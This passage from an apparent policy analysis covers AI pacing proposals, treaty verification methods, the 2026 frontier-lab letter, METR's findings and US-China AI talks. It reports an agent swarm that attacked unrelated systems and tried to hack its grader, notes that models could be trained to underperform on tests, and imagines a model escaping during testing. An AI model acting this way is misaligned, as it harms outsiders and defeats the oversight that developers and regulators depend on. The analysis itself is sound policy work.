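- Inspections might expose military or commercial secrets.
- Governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers.
- The United States would give up its technological lead.

American companies would lose their lead gradually. They could keep using their existing models, many more capable than anything China could legally train, but their advantage in chips would no longer help them build better ones. Scher and colleagues answer the concern about abuse of power by saying that without a treaty, as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence.

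Supporters of a short pause at the last moment could argue that a halt of decades is unnecessary because advanced AI might soon do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help might not be capable or trustworthy enough. Waiting also makes a treaty harder to enforce. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to stop people from running it as well as from training others, and this requires closer surveillance because running a model takes fewer chips than training one.

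The draft allows governments to begin by exchanging information and building confidence, then add limits as political support grows. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

### What inspectors could see

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that to check compliance with the treaty, governments need to know where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. No single method provides all of this information.

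| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy monitoring | Large data centres and their power supplies | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Yes |
| Chip registry | Where new chips go after they leave the factory | Smuggled chips, and older chips nobody declares | Only in parts, such as export records |
| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites | Yes, in other fields |
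| Location checks by signal delay | Chips that are not where their owners say | Chips that are switched off or never registered | In early form |
| Devices on network cables | Data entering and leaving a group of chips | Sites without the devices | In research |
| On-chip mechanisms | Which program a chip ran | Older chips without the feature | On some leading chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Projects whose staff keep quiet | Yes, but without a treaty to support them |

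Satellites and energy records are most useful for finding very large projects. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from photographs of their cooling equipment. A training run of 10^26 operations lasting 100 days would need roughly 23,000 H100s, which use as much electricity as 27,000 American homes. A run of the same length at the treaty's limit of 10^24 would need only about 235, using about as much electricity as a large supermarket. Satellites could help to find a secret project as large as today's frontier training runs, but not one that only just exceeded the limit.

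A registry is easier to set up for new chips than for existing ones, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Epoch's low and high estimates of smuggling differ by 1.3 million H100s, enough for more than 5,000 training runs at the limit. Scher and colleagues propose searching for existing chips using sales records, intelligence and surprise inspections. They do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, since each government would suspect the other of hiding some chips.

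*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and checks based on signal delay as new but not invasive. In a delay check, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A quick reply can therefore show that a chip registered in Malaysia has not moved to Beijing, but a slow one is weaker evidence that it has moved, because networks add their own delays.

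The hardest task is to find out what the chips are computing without exposing their owner's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford University, proposes a method based on digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a set of data. It does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code.

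Suppose the United States wants to check a Chinese data centre. Trusted equipment there records fingerprints of the programs and data in use. China later sends the originals to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Software there confirms that the originals match the fingerprints and checks whether the training followed the rules. It reports only the result, so American officials never see the Chinese model.

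The trusted equipment could be built into the AI chips or separate from them. Some leading chips can already run a program privately and certify which program they ran. But new features designed for a treaty would take several years to reach enough chips, and nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think separate devices on network cables might be ready within months, because manufacturers could make them on older production lines that both governments can watch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a version that monitors the link between a data centre and the outside world.

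Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not reliably check rules on data centre computation in 2025, but probably could after a few years of serious work. Their assumptions are pessimistic, and include rapid algorithmic progress and training spread over many small sites. Rules for AI inside weapons would remain very difficult to check, because armies do not want rivals examining their equipment.

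A treaty signed now would therefore have to rely on human inspectors at first. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside data centre staff, examine the hardware and question employees. It compares secret training under these conditions to taking off from an airport without the control tower noticing. The comparison is convincing for declared data centres, but a secret one would have no inspectors to notice the training.

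Nuclear inspectors have also faced the problem of checking a treaty. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) studies how the methods of the UN's nuclear agency might apply to AI. Until 1991 the agency mainly checked material that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency later gained wider access in countries that agreed to it.

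Banned research would be even harder to detect than a secret data centre, because a new algorithm may start as a few lines in a notebook. But testing it takes chips, which inspectors can look for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that publishing detection methods could help people evade them.

### When better algorithms replace chips

In December 2026, Anthropic gave new evidence about how much limits on computation can achieve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some of the most capable models in the world. Outsiders had usually assumed that the training runs were much larger.

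The number matters because California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic had supported that threshold. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said the threshold could miss highly capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June. The disclosure reflects well on Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but the lower threshold would bring more of its own models under regulation.

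The draft treaty limits training to 10^24 operations, a hundred times less than 10^26, which leaves some room for better algorithms. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates an improvement of about sixfold a year, which would shorten the time to two and a half years. The limit on training could not stay effective for decades unless the limits on research also worked or governments kept lowering it.

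Limits on chips would still slow research, because new algorithms have to be tested. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress as proportional to researchers' labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute raised to the power 0.45. In that model, cutting research compute by 90 percent slows progress by about 65 percent. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should limit the chips used for experiments as well as for the final training run.

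OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested another measure in November, based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers call the error in these predictions "loss", and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. But Kaplan found that later training can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

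Kaplan would instead combine tests of finished models with a measure of how much AI is speeding up research, checked by auditors inside the companies. These measures are closer to the danger than a count of operations, but they are harder to use between hostile governments. A developer could train a model to do badly on the tests or hide its best model, whereas a large data centre is hard to disguise.

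### What earlier treaties could check

Arms control treaties have usually limited activities that each side could observe. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because instruments could not reliably distinguish small ones from earthquakes. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year and Moscow offered no more than three. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers carried out more underground tests after it than tests of any kind before it. France and China did not sign, and both later tested bombs in the atmosphere.

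The SALT agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, because satellites could count silos and submarines. It did not limit warheads, which were hidden from satellites inside the missiles. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads. A treaty that limited AI training but not research would have the same flaw, since better algorithms get more capability from each computing operation.

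Closer inspection became possible when the American and Soviet governments both wanted it. Harack and colleagues point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which new ways of checking missiles helped make possible. The treaty allowed inspections that few people would have thought likely ten years earlier. American inspectors stayed at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

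The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The United States had already ended its programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but knew little about the programme's size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

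Large data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories, which can pass for vaccine plants, and the draft AI treaty would allow inspections. But its ban on AI research is much more like the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet case suggests that thousands of scientists can keep a secret for more than a decade when speaking up is dangerous, so whistleblowers would be a weak safeguard in China if all other checks failed.

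### Would it slow only one side?

Opponents of a treaty think China would cheat. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an American commentary against slowing AI, argues that nobody could check an agreement with Beijing, because AI development gives off no gas for satellites to measure and inspectors could not search an enormous country under authoritarian rule. It concludes that an agreement would restrain only the United States. The commentary compares such a treaty to the Paris climate agreement, in which the United States promised prompt cuts in emissions while China promised only that its emissions would peak around 2030.

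The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence that a government can sign a ban and break it on a huge scale for years before anyone can prove it. The Soviet Union did not gain a decisive advantage from those weapons, but a country that secretly built superintelligence might. The climate comparison does not support the point about cheating, because the complaint there is that China promised too little, and equal limits on AI would avoid that problem.

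Supporters can answer that inspectors only need to catch a dangerous project before it succeeds, even if they miss other violations. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of discovering a secret project in any month, a project that needs two years has about an 8 percent chance of staying hidden to the end. If better algorithms shorten the project to six months, that chance rises to 53 percent. The treaty's limits on chips and research therefore also help inspectors, because slower projects give them more time to find violations.

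Detecting a violation helps only if someone can then stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries allowed to keep their chips could break the treaty quickly. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade to rebuild, but most present uses of AI would also end. They chose to keep the chips under guard because they thought governments would be more likely to accept that.

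A government also has less reason to cheat if it fears losing control of its own superintelligence, as in the game models. This fear cannot replace inspections, because it offers no reassurance to a government whose rival does not share it.

Even if only the United States slowed down, it might lose less of its lead than opponents expect. Chinese companies would have less American work to copy, so ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would probably lose part of its lead but not all of it. This is a good argument for a modest American slowdown without a treaty. It does not apply to a treaty that halts development for decades, because China would eventually overtake the United States if it ignored the treaty.

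The objection also assumes that China would be the country resisting inspection, but most of the chips to inspect would be American, because the United States has far more AI compute. To learn what is happening in Chinese data centres, the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors check many more of its own.

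## The 2026 call to slow down while staying ahead

A treaty like MIRI's would eventually end the American lead in AI. In 2026 many people inside the leading companies asked for something milder, a slowdown that would give safety researchers more time while keeping the United States ahead of China.

### From a letter to an essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By 2 August there were 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI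 and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026).

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories were not yet asking for a slowdown, which made the letter easy to support. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

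The signatories also acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but the companies' stated wish to slow down together fits a trust game better.

Over the summer, AI agents from several companies attacked outside computer systems during tests. Then, on 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay setting out a plan for slowing down. His company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead of most competitors, so it had a large stake in any new rules.

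Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer because it was helping to build its successors. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also alarmed him. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed some of its members for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

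Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can plan, deceive and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach a critical level of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies use the time well.

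### Three steps and four possible agreements

The first step is for each frontier company to give a team of independent evaluators much the same access as its own employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents and broken promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

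In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law, so the companies would need help from their governments. Amodei asked the US government for a waiver.

The third step is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei describes four, which Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists from the easiest to the hardest:

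1. Governments ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. They test models before release for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. They set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
4. They substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

The first two would hardly affect the race, since a country can refuse to help terrorists and still build superintelligence as fast as it can. Only the speed limit and the general slowdown would give safety researchers more time, and Amodei expects these to be the hardest to get.

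In May, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei kept that aim in September. He still wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models from theft and stop unauthorised distillation, so that China could not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Washington, Silicon Valley and Beijing respond

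Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He wrote that safety measures have significant costs but pacing would be worth them, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI had already paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after its own security incidents, and it put off its stock market listing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right."

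These endorsements committed the companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had accepted the whole plan, and none of the four men had named a rate of progress that would be slow enough. Musk's support was especially surprising. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the heads of SpaceXAI, Meta and Nvidia had each telephoned President Trump in August to object to a proposed industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading companies, and the proposal died.

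Trump rejected the call the day after the essay appeared. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that there could be guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Soon afterwards he phoned Nvidia chief Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience over speakerphone that the whole thing was a hoax.

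Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their AI safe, citing Meta's decision to delay an AI agent called Muse over safety concerns without demanding that competitors do the same. His example shows that a company will sometimes delay a product that might embarrass it. It is weaker evidence that a company will do so when the danger falls mostly on other people. OpenAI's swarm attacked outsiders, not the company's customers, who therefore had no particular reason to punish it.

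The Indian Express collected the views of other prominent people, who divided in less predictable ways.

| Person | Position | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft | Supports pacing and embedded evaluators | AI must stay under human control, but a handful of companies should not control the oversight |
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | Wants enforceable standards and independent tests | Is wary of imposing a speed on everybody else |
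| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | Thinks a company should slow down if it is losing control of its own systems | Considers predictions of an apocalypse unscientific |
| Jack Dorsey, former head of Twitter | Supports independent tests but not limits that leading companies control | Protecting a commercial advantage is not a safety goal |
| Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir | Opposes the safety movement | It lets imagined catastrophes outweigh present costs |
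| David Krueger, AI researcher at the University of Montreal | Wants an immediate, indefinite international moratorium | Regulation cannot make more powerful AI safe |
| Barack Obama, former president | Wants Democrats to put AI regulation at the centre of their programme | The technology is moving very fast in private hands |

Commercial interest explains some of this, since Nvidia sells more chips when companies race and Palantir sells AI to the armed forces. But it does not explain why Altman accepted a proposal that might have kept his company behind Anthropic.

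The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The article was not a formal response from the Chinese government. Amodei had made this reading easy by asking for tighter chip controls in the same essay. Other Americans wanted to raise pacing with China directly. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged both governments to discuss it at their September talks.

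Trump's refusal was also only partial. That autumn he and several leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to police themselves. According to Amodei, the accord recommended that the whole industry adopt measures similar to embedded evaluators. The administration could accept outside scrutiny of American companies as long as it was voluntary and did not slow them down.

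### Is AI progress really speeding up?

Amodei's case depends on his claim that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. On 5 November, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published the best evidence on this. Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One piece of evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, their best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up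 came from using AI in research. They also found no shortage of compute, data or ideas that seemed likely to stop the acceleration within a year.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If progress only doubled, either staff imagined most of that gain or slower parts of the work cancelled it out. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for an experiment to run.

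The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the test scores support a smaller estimate. One of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Ord finds that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before after allowing for that jump. METR's researchers based their conclusion more on other evidence, but Anthropic removed most of it from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

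Readers therefore have to trust METR. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objects that it shares investors and staff with Anthropic. But its finding was unflattering to Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown while the company's own work sped up. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring if it began making more than two years' progress in one. It reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two, while its private figures came to 1.97.

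Even Ord's lower estimate supports Amodei's claim that progress has sped up. It is still unclear whether messier work has accelerated as much as tasks that are easy to grade, and whether other companies have seen the same effect.

### What Anthropic gave up

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed that American law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next ones.

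Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved staff to security work, where they fixed more than 18,000 problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called the delays costly.

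Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the 14-day offer nearly left him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

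The embedded evaluators have also fallen short of the original promise so far. thezvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting them in but says they do not have an employee's full access, because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

### Can the United States slow down and stay ahead?

Amodei defends the call by arguing that the United States would give up little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". Whether he is right depends mostly on how fast China is advancing.

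Suppose models will become dangerous after two more years of progress at the ordinary pace of 2024 and 2025. American companies moving at twice that pace would reach that point in 12 months. If China is seven months of ordinary progress behind, it has 31 months of such progress to cover. The United States could then delay reaching that point until just before China does.

| China's pace | China arrives after | Extra time the United States could take |
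|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31 months | Up to 19 months |
| One and a half times ordinary | About 21 months | Up to about 9 months |
| Twice ordinary | 15.5 months | Up to 3.5 months |

Amodei can take his extra year and still finish first if recursive self-improvement has sped up only the American companies, but he can take only a few months if Chinese companies have sped up just as much. He therefore combines pacing with chip controls and measures against distillation, which are meant to keep Chinese companies from speeding up too.

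The evidence does not settle which row is right. Chinese models did not fall clearly further behind in 2026, although Anthropic's progress doubled. Chinese companies may have sped up too, or they may have fallen further behind models that American companies have not released. If Chinese companies kept up mainly by copying, they would slow down when American companies did, and the United States could safely take more time than the lower rows suggest.

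Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small Chinese lead would be the disaster Amodei describes. A slightly better model does not by itself give a country more factories, energy, engineers or allies. Bauschard also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make these advantages irrelevant. If a narrow lead matters less than Amodei thinks, the United States can safely slow down more than he proposes.

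### Would China accept a speed limit?

A speed limit that applied equally to both countries would leave China as many months behind as before. Amodei compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while preserving each country's deterrent. But when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their launchers in 1972, the Soviet Union already had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Amodei is asking China to accept second place, which nobody asked of the Soviet Union, and he wants to restrict China's chips at the same time.

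Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, makes this point with the game model of Roussel and colleagues. He places Amodei's plan in the model's Subversion world, where only the leader pauses, and argues that greater fear of catastrophe in the trailing country ends this situation, while a shortage of chips does not. He complains that Amodei devoted three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

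Sinha is right that only fear would make the laggard stop, but the same model supports a more favorable view of chip controls than his. A much larger lead leaves a racing laggard almost no chance of winning and makes it only slightly harder to persuade to pause. With the settings used earlier, the laggard would join a pause once the harm from a catastrophe reached 3.6 times the value of a safe win, and widening the capability gap from 0.2 to 0.5 raises that threshold to about 4.1. Controls could therefore make a unilateral slowdown much safer while making an agreement a little less likely. The model leaves out resentment, which the Global Times article suggests would be considerable.

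The United States would lose very little by sharing what companies learn from dangerous incidents, and doing so might raise China's estimate of the danger. Sharing would work best if the reports included enough technical detail for Chinese engineers to reproduce the dangerous behaviour in their own models.

### Measuring the pace

Satellites cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself. As Sinha puts it, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes when seen from outside.

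METR's researchers had weeks of access to Anthropic, which cooperated, and still could only narrow the rate to between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. If the law had set a limit of 1.5 times, they could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was breaking it. Inspectors from a rival country would get far less help than METR did.

A waiting period avoids much of this problem, because evaluators would only have to check whether a company had used a particular model for research before a particular date. That seems feasible in an American company with evaluators in the building. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would require Chinese companies to let foreigners, or evaluators whom Americans trusted, into their laboratories. The waiting period would also apply only to models that a company declared.

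### Who would set the rules?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic is winning that competition, and Karpf does not think the industry should regulate itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country, protected by an antitrust waiver, would decide how fast everyone else may advance.

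A limit on progress may lock in the current ranking of AI companies, and large companies can more easily afford expensive tests. Sacks also says the leading companies do not need permission to slow down. Altman, who runs one of them, made a similar point when he said OpenAI could improve safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption.

But a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to competitors, which is why Anthropic's delays were so short. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, so it is not obvious that the company has captured its regulators. It is more practical to ask who employs the evaluators. Bank examiners work for the government, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators and can remove information from what they publish. If a public body hired the evaluators and decided what to keep secret, the leading companies would find it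 harder to bend the rules in their favour.

### Why people who agree still divide

Amodei, Krueger and Häggström all think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risk very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. Slowing to 50 does not help much if the driver cannot see the edge. To answer this, Amodei has to argue that tests on current models let developers see far enough ahead. METR's experience gives some reason to doubt that, because as its researchers received more data, they changed their minds several times about what might limit Anthropic's progress.

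Amodei also rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi asks whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. An opponent of an American pause who worries only about China should say yes, but one who also thinks that AI's benefits are too great to delay, or that AI is safe enough with care, may say no. Amodei gives all of these reasons, so it is hard to tell how much he would concede if China agreed to stop.

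Trump and Amodei agree that the United States must stay ahead of China, but they disagree about whether losing control of AI is a serious possibility. Trump's only aim is to keep the lead, so he sees a slowdown as wasting it. Amodei wants to use part of the lead to work on safety.

### What the public wants

Most Americans want both a slowdown and a lead over China. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September found that people wanted to slow AI down, very few wanted to stop it altogether, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). This is close to Amodei's position and leaves the same tension unresolved.

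When pollsters asked voters to choose in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred developing AI carefully and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The pollsters did not mention what might happen if China got ahead, so the result probably overstates how many people would accept losing the lead.

An AP-NORC poll reported in October 2026 found that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About 8 in 10 considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, who cared more about competing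 with China.

Trump's refusal to slow down was therefore unpopular with the public and divided his own party. In the same poll, 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI. His opponents had gained little from this, since about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats thought their own party would handle it better.

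## Talks between Washington and Beijing, and what a bargain would take

Less than two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Talks like these could lead to limits on what each country develops, such as caps on training runs. They could also do no more than make misunderstandings less likely, as an emergency phone line does. Only limits on development would slow a race, and the two governments had not agreed on any by December 2026.

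| Meeting | Result for AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | No joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's own summary |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan to open a dialogue | Officials' statements |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, and a channel for reporting incidents | Separate American and Chinese lists |
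| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A promise of more cooperation | Chinese summary |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions | One American official's account |

### From Geneva to Washington

At talks in Geneva, the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and now campaigns for tighter chip controls, gives much the same account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Both accounts are American, and Chinese officials might say they raised the subject that mattered most to them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with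 technical experts.

Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also promised to develop military AI prudently, according to the White House statement quoted in Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak report. Neither side gave up much by making the nuclear promise, because the United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022 and neither leader had much to gain from letting a computer start a nuclear war. McGuire thinks it is probably the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) urged Trump to put the promise in a formal text and make it verifiable. It also noted that in February 2026 both countries refused to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 others supported.

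Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The first session was held in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of a round of trade talks. Trade negotiators are well placed to bargain over chips but less able to judge whether a model is dangerous.

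### What the two governments wrote down

The American and Chinese texts from the September summit are nearly identical on AI. In both, the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and the two countries will create a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese version, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) prints in full, puts the next exchange "in" November, while the American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), puts it "by" November.

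The most visible difference is the name. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed on this term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He uses it to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't show that the two governments discussed AI far more capable than people.

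Neither text mentions pacing, which the Center for American Progress had urged the two sides to discuss. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and said its lead was a year or more, well above most estimates. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take this for an attack, and a prompt call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But the caller would have to admit that an American company had lost control of a model, and the Chinese would have to believe it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has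 said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Chinese officials would also have to take the call. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart by phone.

### What happened in Shenzhen

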